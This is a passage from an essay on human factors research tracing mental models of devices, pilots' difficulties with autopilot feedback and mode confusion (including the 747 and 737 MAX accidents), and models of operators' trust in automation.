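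The starship story might simply have made the task more fun. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) describes a third experiment that separated the story from the wiring. One group learned the connections with the story, and another learned them without it, with the phasers renamed a "pulser" and the booster a "buffer". A third group studied pages that never mentioned the controls and instead covered invented physics about dilithium crystals and energon rings. The fourth group learned nothing about the inside of the device.

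Both groups that knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions to deal with a situation. The group with the invented physics needed 17.7, and the group with neither needed 24.3. So knowing which control sat on which path, together with the idea that power flows along the paths, helped people. Kieras's conclusion that the story was unimportant is a little too firm, because the two groups that didn't know the connections had only five people each, and a study that small could easily miss a modest benefit.

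Kieras and Bovair concluded from these results that knowing how a device works helps if it lets the user infer what to do, even if that knowledge is shallow and incomplete. This narrows Norman's claim considerably. They expected such knowledge to matter when the device is new or faulty, the goal is unfamiliar, or the user has half forgotten the procedure. They expected it to help little when the device is simple or the user is well practised, which is why telephone callers can ignore the switching network.

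### Knowing how to use it and knowing how it works

The rote learners were not ignorant of the panel. They had a functional model, meaning knowledge of what a device does and how to use it. The others also had a structural model, meaning knowledge of how it works inside. (An experiment in 2026 applied the same distinction to an AI writing assistant.)

Richard Young drew a related contrast in the early 1980s from an analysis of pocket calculators, and Smith and Collins (1983) summarise it in *Applied Cognitive Science*. One possibility is that the user has a surrogate, a working mental replica of the machine. Hewlett-Packard supplied one for its stack calculator as a diagram of four registers called X, Y, Z and T. To work out 6 ÷ (3 + 5), the user keys in 6, 3 and 5, pressing ENTER after the first two. The 5 is now in X, the 3 in Y and the 6 in Z. Pressing + replaces the 5 and the 3 with 8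 in X and moves the 6 down to Y. Pressing ÷ then divides Y by X to give 0.75. Someone who can follow the numbers through the registers can predict the result of any sequence of keys.

Young doubted that people normally understand calculators in this way. He thought they rely on a mapping from tasks to actions, in which they know arithmetic and which keys go with each part of it. An algebraic calculator with brackets makes the mapping easy. On the simple four-function calculator that Young analysed, the same sum required 3 + 5 ÷ = 6 =, which hardly resembles it. Norman advised designers to make the machine's workings clear, but Young's contrast implies that they can instead match the keys to the sum so well that users don't need to think about the workings.

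Young's surrogate differs slightly from a structural model. Carroll and Olson (1987), who edited *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* for the US National Research Council, point out that a surrogate only has to give the same outputs as the machine. If it produces them by a different process, it cannot explain why the machine behaves as it does. Young also found it very hard to construct an adequate surrogate even for a hand-held calculator, which makes it doubtful that ordinary users have one in their heads.

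A calculator experiment by Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran shows when a structural model helps. They taught some students step-by-step sequences for standard calculations and others how the registers and the stack worked. According to Carroll and Olson, the two groups did equally well on standard problems, but the group with the model did better on new ones. Gentner and Schumacher found something similar when people moved from one device to another. Gentner reports that people who understood what caused what in the first device transferred its operating procedure more successfully, though the benefit depended heavily on how well the old model matched the new device.

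In 1983 Stuart Card and colleagues published GOMS, a theory that predicted fairly accurately how long people took to do routine work with text editors and graphics programs, even though it included no structural model of the device. It describes a user's knowledge as goals, operators (single actions such as a key press), methods, and rules for selecting a method. But it covered only performance without errors, and Carroll and Olson note that even skilled users spend at least a quarter of their time making errors and recovering from them. A structural model ought to be useful after an error, when the user no longer has a routine to follow.

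### Can anyone find the model in the head?

William Rouse and Nancy Morris, engineers who studied the operators of industrial plants, asked how a researcher could know what mental model a person had. They began the 1985 report version of their review, *On Looking into the Black Box* (published in a journal in 1986), by complaining that many authors used "mental model" to mean knowledge in general. Researchers who used the term this way, they argued, would discover only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks".

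They proposed a stricter definition, in which a mental model is whatever enables a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. But they doubted that anyone could fully identify a person's mental model, because researchers see only behaviour, which depends on what people notice and how they carry out their decisions as well as on what they believe. If researchers assume that the operator's model is perfect, the only candidate is the machine itself, but if it may be imperfect, there are infinitely many candidates, and several may fit the behaviour equally well.

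Three studies of prediction illustrate the trouble. In each, participants watched a series of values and predicted how it would continue, and the researchers concluded that participants' mental models gave the wrong weight to earlier values. Rouse and Morris suggest that participants may have been using other cues, such as how often the series changed direction. The participants' models might then have been the best possible ones for those cues. Researchers cannot tell from the predictions alone which account is right.

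Asking people does not solve this problem. Air traffic controllers found it hard to put their "picture" of the traffic into words, perhaps because it was visual. Operators in a study of process control explained what they would do and then did something different. The question can also change the answer. Kempton's informant Bill invented part of a theory about his parents' furnace during the interview. Rouse and Morris compared this effect to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, suggesting that the more thoroughly a researcher probes a person's present model, the more the probing alters how that model develops. They admitted that the comparison was pure conjecture.

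Carroll and Olson found that the literature could not agree on what the models were models of, or whose they were. The owner might be the user, the software engineer or the psychologist, and the subject might be the task, the screen and commands, or the program's internal workings. Some researchers even used "mental model" for their own picture of the user's memory. This is the confusion that Norman's notation was supposed to prevent. Carroll and Olson went on to say that the most basic question, whether people construct and use mental models at all, was still far from an answer. Most of the evidence came from people's own reports, which could be rationalisations after the event, and from studies in which teaching a model sometimes helped. (Their review also says that Kieras and Bovair found no benefit from teaching a model, which contradicts the original reports.)

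Gentner, one of the defenders, agrees that asking people is not enough, since they often cannot put all their knowledge into words. Researchers can instead set problems on which two models lead to different mistakes, as in the study of people who pictured electric current as water or as a crowd. They can also compare response times and eye movements. These methods can rule out a particular rival model, but they cannot single out one model from an infinite number, a limit that also applies in most sciences.

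Kieras answered the charge of vagueness by writing a computer program that contained the panel's diagram and general rules about how power flows. The program worked out how to operate the panel. It also predicted where people would pause, on the assumption that they pause longer before a step that takes more inference, and the timings from the third experiment supported the predictions. So the idea of a mental model can be made exact, at least for a panel of this size. Rouse and Morris would still have objected that a different program might produce the same pauses.

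The teaching experiments avoid much of the difficulty, because the researchers know what they taught and can compare people who learned it with people who did not. In Norman's terms, they varied C(t), the expert's description, and never had to capture M(t), the user's own beliefs. The two did differ, as some people who had passed the quiz apparently thought that the knob let power into an accumulator, when it only let power out. The experiments therefore show that teaching this description helped, and the thinking aloud suggests that people reasoned from something like it. Rouse and Morris reached a similar conclusion, urging researchers to stop looking for the "true" model and ask which findings are useful for design and training.

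### From a control panel to a power plant

Training for large systems gave less encouraging results. Rouse and Morris list five studies of process control in which teaching operators the underlying theory did not improve their performance and sometimes made it worse. In a 1959 study, maintenance technicians knew the most theory just after their training, when they were also worst at finding faults. Three years later they had forgotten much of the theory but were better at the job. Students who learned the general principles behind some mathematics were better at answering questions about it, while those who learned the calculating techniques were better at solving the problems.

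These results fit Kieras and Bovair's third experiment quite well, even though they seem to contradict the paper. An operator can learn real thermodynamics or fictional energon rings and still not know which valve to turn. Rouse and Morris concluded that theory is useful only in the right form and with guidance on when to apply it. The experiments therefore support teaching operators how the controls connect to the parts that matter for the job. They don't support the belief that more knowledge alone improves performance.

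It is uncertain how far even that advice extends. The panel had eight controls and lights, an accurate diagram and four kinds of malfunction, and it changed only when somebody operated it. Kieras and Bovair warned that the model of a very complex system might be too complex to be worth learning. The alternative is to teach procedures, which generally worked at least as well as principles in the studies that Rouse and Morris reviewed. But large plants produce unforeseen situations, and nobody can write procedures for those in advance.

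Automation makes this harder because it takes over the routine work and leaves people with the unusual cases. It may also deprive them of the practice they need for those cases. Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens trained some people to control a simulated system by hand and others to monitor an automatic controller, then had both groups watch for failures under automatic control. The people trained in manual control detected failures better. According to Rouse and Morris, Kessel and Wickens concluded that manual practice had taught people to make better use of the available cues, and that the two groups' mental models drew on different kinds of information.

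## Pilots and automation that says too little, 1983 to the 737 MAX

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are likely to handle unusual cases badly when automation leaves them only those cases. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She noticed that engineers often automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

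Operators are left mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

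The operator also needs long-term knowledge of how the process behaves and a current picture of what it is doing. People gain the long-term knowledge by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The current picture takes time to form. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

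Watching is also hard. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes faster and better decisions than a person, a person cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

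Bainbridge recommended regular practice, on the real process or in a simulator, and automatic systems that fail obviously. She thought the most reliable automation might require the most training, because its operators would so rarely have to step in. She also speculated that an operator with a perfectly clear display might learn little about the plant behind it, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning.

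### Three flights and a talkative first officer

Norman accepted most of this diagnosis but disagreed about the cause. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, written for a Royal Society meeting in 1989 and published in 1990, he argued that crews get into trouble because their automation gives them too little feedback, not because they have too much automation. He based the argument on three flights.

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. This would normally have turned the plane right, but the autopilot compensated until it could no longer do so. The plane then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered control.

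Another flight had lost fuel from one wing. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2 when he noticed the level in tank 3 dropping, and the captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing through a window. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned well to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The plane then began to roll because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Until then, no one had noticed that the autopilot was turning the wheel to keep the plane level.

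The remaining case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod, and the captain died. The first officer had remarked that they were too low, and the captain had not replied. The first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly already dead. The captain hardly ever replied, and he often flew low. He was the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to pretend to be subtly incapacitated during simulated approaches. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

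Norman then proposed a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's seat, both are a kind of automation. If an engine weakens or fuel leaks, the autopilot silently corrects for it, whereas the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain would then look for the reason, as the captain of the leaking plane did when the second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading he couldn't explain.

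The Cape Cod crash supports Norman's claim that a lack of feedback can cause an accident without any automation, but it also weakens his thought experiment. The human captain was as uninformative as an autopilot, even when he was well. Norman's answer was that a properly trained crew would have made and acknowledged the standard calls, so he was comparing an ordinary autopilot with a good colleague. He planned to test the comparison formally, but the paper contains no results.

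Feedback mattered to Norman because the system image in a modern cockpit consists largely of displays. He argued that after someone gives an automatic system a command, they can update their mental model of it only through feedback. He used "mental model" here to cover both long-term knowledge and the current picture, which Bainbridge had separated. The crews in his cases mainly lacked the current picture of what the autopilot was doing. Over years, though, a pilot who never sees what an autopilot is doing will also have trouble learning how it works.

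Norman thought the feedback was missing because the automation works without it. An engineer whose task is to build a device that keeps the plane level can finish it without making the device report anything to the pilots.

### What the 747's crew knew

The accident investigation complicates Norman's account of the China Airlines flight, in which he described the crew as unaware of the developing problem. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the crew noticed almost at once that the engine was not responding and spent the next few minutes trying to restart it. They did not notice how hard the autopilot was working to keep the wings level.

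| Time | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° down on the left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the most the autopilot could apply | About 3° down on the left |
| 10:13:58 | Still at about the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | Still at about the limit | 23° down on the right |
| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° down on the right |

The engine stopped at about 10:12:42. This autopilot could not move the rudder, which is the proper control for a plane with more thrust on one side. The captain's training manual told pilots in this situation to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred. He didn't, and he left the autopilot on for three minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began. The NTSB thought that, with his experience, he should have known the autopilot's limits. He presumably had this long-term knowledge but did not act on it.

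The captain was watching the airspeed, which was falling dangerously. He did not routinely check the wheel, and his hands were not on it. The instrument that showed the plane's bank was right beside the airspeed indicator, but he did not notice the bank until he disconnected the autopilot. The first officer had told him that the speed was dropping, but by the time he said that the plane was banking right, the captain was already disconnecting the autopilot.

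The plane fell into cloud, and all three attitude indicators showed an extreme bank. Both pilots concluded that the indicators had failed, but the NTSB found that they were working. The flight engineer wrongly decided that the other three engines had stopped as well. Within about a minute, the crew went from relying too much on the autopilot to disbelieving their instruments.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It also wrote that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control, which is much the same as Norman's complaint. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Norman's imaginary first officer, who wonders aloud what is happening, would have told this crew something they already knew. A warning that the autopilot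 had reached its limit would have been more useful. It could have sounded at 10:13:43, when the wings were still almost level, 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

### Attention, and "intermediate" intelligence

Norman conceded that none of his three crews technically lacked information. This kind of autopilot moves the pilots' own controls, so in both automated cases the turned wheel was in front of the crew, but nobody drew attention to it.

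While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator, which he describes in a footnote. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though this time he had read the report of the original incident. The participants decided afterwards that the wheel was not a very noticeable clue. This was one run with one crew, but it suggests that understanding a clue is not always enough to make someone notice it. The second officer knew what the wheel meant, but routine cockpit work kept his attention elsewhere.

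Norman thought alarms were a poor way to give feedback, because each instrument sounds its own whenever a single value crosses a threshold, and crews get too many unreliable warnings. He wanted continual, unobtrusive information, more like cockpit conversation, but admitted that nobody knew how to design it. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was correcting more than usual, or that the wrong fuel tank was emptying, but the next incident would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. A general solution would require a machine that understood the aircraft and monitored its own monitoring.

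From this he concluded that the automation of the time had an "intermediate" level of intelligence, which tended to maximise difficulties. It could take over the flying, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as colleagues do. He therefore argued that designers should make it either less or more intelligent.

Norman's conclusion goes further than his evidence. He did not compare automation at three levels, and he acknowledged that accident rates had fallen as airlines introduced more of it, so the intermediate kind was apparently safer overall than what it replaced. He also didn't separate an autopilot's ability to fly from its ability to report what it is doing, though it can be good at one and bad at the other. His cases show that good flying with poor reporting is dangerous. An autopilot that flew better but reported no more might fail later and less often, with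 a crew even less prepared to take over, as Bainbridge's argument about reliable automation implies. She had described this fault in 1983, when she wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the failure is beyond control. Her remedy was for the automatic system to monitor whatever it controls for unusual movements, which requires much less intelligence than holding a conversation.

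### Modes that change by themselves

The autopilots in Norman's cases were fairly simple. By the early 1990s many airliners had a flight management system, a computer that could follow a programmed route, climb, descend and manage the engines. It worked in modes, each with its own rules, and offered at least five ways to change altitude. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Ordinary gadgets have modes too, but a flight management system can change mode without a command from the pilot, for instance when it reaches a chosen altitude.

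Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots understood such a system. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what each pilot did. The researchers built the flight around events they expected to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge, and asked questions during the quieter stretches.

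Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 failed each of seven other tasks. In one of these, about an abandoned take-off, the researchers asked each pilot just before departure how to stop the plane at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, this device pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. When the researchers asked them directly, three of the 16 realised their mistake and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand to be safe. Of the four who answered correctly, one thought that disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. That pilot would have stopped safely, with an adequate functional model of the throttle but no structural one.

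The 16 pilots were describing a procedure, not performing it, so the result shows a gap in their knowledge but not how many would have lost control of a real plane. To test attention, the researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the plane down to the runway during the final approach. The matching indications vanished from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at it. The researchers did not time them precisely, but they reasonably doubted that making a symbol disappear is a good way to announce a fault.

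Experience helped mainly with everyday operation. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed substantially on only three tasks in the flight. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots learn a few reliable methods and keep to them, so the gaps in their models rarely cause trouble and nothing prompts them to fill those gaps. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Others could recite a fact about the system but did not use it when the situation required it.

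Sarter and Woods did not test better displays or training, so they could not separate the effects of poor knowledge from those of poor feedback. They thought each made the other worse. A pilot who sees little of what the system is doing learns little from experience, and a faulty model makes it harder to interpret what the displays do show.

A smaller experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comes closer to isolating the effect of the display. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, asked 12 airline pilots to fly simulated landings by setting the angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly put the autopilot into the mode that controls the rate of descent instead, and the plane sank too fast. Ten of the 12 did not notice this until they were well below the proper path. These pilots had chosen the right mode,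 so their error was failing to notice that the autopilot was in a different one.

### Running the pilot's model against the machine

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system behaves in a way its operator does not expect. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, showed how a computer could search for such surprises before an aircraft flies. He described both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the conditions a system can be in and the rules for which events move it from one to another. A program can then run the two together through every possible sequence of events and report any point at which they no longer match.

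His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated two-hour missions. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that would make the autopilot level off there. Shortly after passing 4,000 feet he changed how the plane was climbing, and a moment later he turned a wheel to make it climb faster. The plane climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and levelled off at about 5,500.

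He was wrong about the cause. The capture function had armed, but close to the chosen altitude the autopilot switches by itself into a special mode that levels the plane off smoothly, and in doing so disarms the function. If the pilot then selects an ordinary climbing mode, nothing is left to stop the climb. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot switched.

Rushby's version uses only a few variables. The autopilot has a pitch mode, which governs how the plane climbs or levels off, and a capture function, which is either armed or not. The plane will level off if capture is armed or the autopilot is already in the levelling mode. In the pilot's simpler model, arming capture means the plane will stop at the chosen altitude, and changing the climb affects only how it gets there. The two models agree as long as the last two columns of this table match.

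| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the plane level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The climb begins | Fixed rate of climb | No | No | No |
| The pilot arms capture | Fixed rate of climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot changes the type of climb | Fixed airspeed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The plane nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot turns the climb wheel | Fixed rate of climb | No | No | Yes |

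The two models' predictions differ only in the last row, but the danger arises in the row above it. The pilot's only clue at that point is that a small window on the display, which had read "ALT", goes blank.

The model has four pitch modes, capture is either armed or not, and the pilot either expects to level off or does not, which gives only 16 combinations. A person could check these by hand, but Rushby used Murφ, a program that engineers routinely apply to designs with tens of millions of states. Murφ tries every possible sequence, whereas test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction, but it works from a much cruder description of both pilot and plane. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot and presented them only to explain the method.

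The method avoids part of the objection that Rouse and Morris raised in the 1980s, that nobody can identify the model in a person's head. Rushby agreed that nobody can observe it directly. But a designer only needs a model that a sensible pilot might hold, perhaps one taken from the training course. If the machine can behave in a way that contradicts that model, the designer has found something worth fixing. Finding no contradiction proves less, because real pilots may believe something else. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of this research by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, likewise describes the proofs as being about a suitably scaled model of the system.

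Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who published a similar method in the same year, also asked how much a pilot's model may safely leave out. They compared the machine with the model its manual and displays give the user, and looked for mismatches. The user may believe the machine is in one mode when it is in another. The user's model may also omit a change the user can set off, or include one the machine will not make. They counted a simplified model as adequate if it had none of these mismatches for the distinctions that matter to the task. This gives a precise meaning to Norman's view that a model can be incomplete and still good.

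Teaching the captain about the levelling mode would probably not have helped. He would have had to notice a blank window within a tenth of a second and stop his hand, which was already moving. If the autopilot had kept capture armed until the plane reached 5,000 feet, his simple model would have been right, and the last row of the table would read "yes" in both columns. Norman's replacement refrigerator solved Norman's problem in the same way.

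### The function missing from the manual

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could not form a correct model of its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because Boeing left this software out of the system image by not explaining it in the pilots' manuals or training. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on a single sensor to determine whether the nose was too high.

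Boeing expected pilots to manage without knowing about the system. It assumed that if the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they had already learned to stop by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. In effect, Boeing relied on pilots having a functional model without a structural one.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond properly. The NTSB noted the same year that Boeing's tests of pilots' reactions had not simulated the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at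 the same time.

The pilots had some feedback, because a large wheel beside each of them turns whenever the stabiliser moves. But another automatic function also turns these wheels during normal flight, so the movement alone did not reveal a fault. The China Airlines captain could have interpreted his control wheel correctly if he had looked at it, whereas the Lion Air pilots could see the stabiliser wheels turning but had never heard of the system that was turning them.

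Even so, a crew could survive an MCAS failure without knowing about the system, and knowing about it did not guarantee survival. A different crew had flown the same Lion Air plane the day before, with the same fault and no more information. They switched off the motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and reached Jakarta. After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded airlines of that procedure, and Boeing told them about MCAS. When a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the crew switched off the motor, but the plane was going so fast that they could not turn the wheel by hand. Judging from the flight recorder's data, they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too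 high. Regulators also required pilots to practise handling an MCAS failure in a simulator.

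## How trust came to explain reliance on automation, 1987 to 2004

Pilots and plant operators often have to decide whether to leave a machine in control without fully understanding it. Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer, studied what he called supervisory control, in which a person starts, watches and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically. From 1975 he argued that trust might affect how people deal with such machines, much as it affects how they deal with one another. Research on mental models had not fully explained these decisions, because two operators can believe the same things about a controller and still disagree about whether to leave it on.

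### A theory borrowed from human relationships

Bonnie Muir turned Sheridan's suggestion into a theory in 1987 by combining two accounts of trust between people. Jieun Lee explains how they fit together in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). The sociologist Bernard Barber thought that trust consists of expecting nature and the moral order to carry on as before, a surgeon to be competent, and anyone with a duty towards us to put our interests first. The psychologist John Rempel and two colleagues, who studied close relationships, thought that trust rests at first on predictability (my partner does what I expect), then on dependability (my partner is a reliable person) and finally on faith (my partner will stand by me in situations we have never faced).

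Muir combined the two accounts, so that each of Barber's expectations could rest on predictability, dependability or faith. For example, an operator may expect an automatic pump to perform competently because it has behaved consistently, because it seems sound, or because they feel sure it will work in conditions nobody has tried. Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would develop in the same order as trust in a partner.

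### The pasteurising plant

In a study published in 1996, Muir and Moray tested the theory by having people run a simulated dairy. In the version that Jieun Lee later rebuilt, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. Operators try to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. They can type in a pump rate or leave the pump on automatic, which matches the flow of incoming milk, but they have to adjust the heater's steam themselves. Muir and Moray varied the quality of the pump's control and of its display, and asked the operators about their trust during the experiment.

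Operators used the automatic pump when they trusted it and ran the pump by hand when they did not. The more they trusted it, the less they watched it. Their trust depended more on the pump's competence than on its "responsibility". According to Lee and See, trust tended to depend on the automation's worst behaviour, and a small unpredictable error damaged it more than a large constant one. This may be because operators can correct for errors they can predict, for example by setting a pump slightly higher if it always delivers a tenth too little. A fault in one controller did not make operators distrust other controllers that worked independently.

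Trust developed in the reverse of the order Muir had predicted. The best predictor of overall trust was faith at first, then dependability, and then predictability. Lee and See explain that the operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of it working, so at first they could judge it only by its purpose. On this view, trust has no fixed stages and grows from whatever information people have.

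Even the reversed order may not be real. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, more people than Muir and Moray had used, dependability predicted trust best from the start and generally continued to. Later runs with engineering students gave a similar result. Lee suggests that the results may differ because people have become more used to automation since the 1980s. The method is also fragile because it compares how well three closely related ratings predict a fourth among a dozen or so people, and a few different answers could change the result. The link between trust and use is better supported, since researchers have found it in several other laboratory tasks and in workplaces.

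### How a fault wears off

John Lee and Neville Moray carried out further experiments on the simulated plant and published them in 1992 and 1994, before the results of Muir's earlier experiments appeared. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments. In the first, he introduced both transient and continuing faults. Neither kind had its full effect on trust immediately. After a transient fault, trust fell and then recovered over several trials. During a continuing fault, Lee and See report, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

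This gradual change suggested an equation in which trust after each run depends partly on trust after the run before. A minimal version is:

T(t) = φT(t−1) + aP(t) − bF(t) + e(t)

T(t) is the operator's trust after run t. The share of earlier trust that carries over is φ, which lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the operator judges the machine afresh after every run, while close to 1 a single fault still lowers trust many runs later. P(t) is how well the plant performed during the run, and a is how much that performance affects trust. F(t) is the size of any fault, and b is how much a fault of a given size lowers trust directly, apart from any harm to performance. The last term, e(t), covers everything else.

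Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ is 0.6, steady performance adds 3.2 points per run on a ten-point scale, and a fault subtracts 3. Without faults, trust settles at 8.

| Run | Trust if the fault occurs once | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

In the first column, the loss shrinks by the same proportion each time, the exponential pattern Lee and See describe. The second column levels off near 0.5, whereas real operators adapted to continuing faults. The equation can reproduce their recovery only if performance improves, or the fault is given less weight, once they have learned to work around it. The operators' understanding of the fault therefore affects the result, even though the equation has no term for it.

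### Trust against self-confidence

Trust alone did not determine whether operators used the automation. They also considered how well they could do the job by hand. In the second experiment, John Lee combined their ratings of trust and self-confidence to predict how much they used three automatic controllers. The same kind of equation expresses the idea:

U(t) = kU(t−1) + c[T(t) − S(t)] + B + e(t)

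Here U(t) is the share of time the operator leaves a controller on automatic, and k is how strongly they stick to their previous habit. S(t) is their self-confidence, and c is how strongly the gap between trust and self-confidence affects them. B is a personal bias for or against automation. If two operators both rate trust at 6, one who rates self-confidence at 4 will tend to automate and one who rates it at 8 will tend to take over, though a strong bias or an old habit can outweigh the gap.

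John Lee's model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. These figures somewhat overstate how much trust and self-confidence explained, because the model also included operators' individual biases. In the third experiment, those biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they reflected real differences between operators as well as improving the fit.

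People can get the comparison between trust and self-confidence wrong by misjudging themselves as well as by misjudging the automation. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In another, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who know the city are perhaps right to stop using the aid sooner, because they have a better alternative, and a clearer explanation of the aid would not change that.

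Trust also affects what an operator can learn. Someone who switches off an automatic pump controller no longer sees how it performs, so they may go on distrusting it after an engineer has repaired it. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust may therefore end up with very different levels, because one uses the controller and gains confidence in it while the other never uses it. A warning display is different because a person can watch it without following it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, later modelled reliance as a long series of decisions in which a preference for automatic or manual control changes over time.

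### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for describing how people use automation and what goes wrong. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without enough regard for how it will affect the people working with it. Operators are then left with whatever tasks the engineers did not automate, as Bainbridge had complained, and this can lead to misuse and disuse.

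Parasuraman and Riley thought that false alarms were a common cause of disuse. They noted that designers often overlook how rare the dangerous condition is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks it correctly reports 99 faults and raises 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. An operator who reacts slowly to this alarm has learned that it is usually false. Making false alarms rarer would help more than teaching the operator how the sensor works.

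Misuse of automation is hard to identify. Operators who monitor reliable automation while doing other work miss failures that people with nothing else to do almost always catch, and experienced pilots do no better. Too much trust could explain this, but Moray argued that checking a reliable machine only occasionally can be the best use of limited attention, in which case an operator may miss a failure without having done anything wrong. Personality does not explain the misses well either. In one study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures under constant reliability, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. In another experiment, returning the monitoring task to people for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of automation failures afterwards.

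Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk influence whether people use automation, but that use is difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much. John Lee's results had been more encouraging, since his equations predicted use well in a simulated dairy with a few controllers and frequent ratings of trust.

### Where understanding runs out

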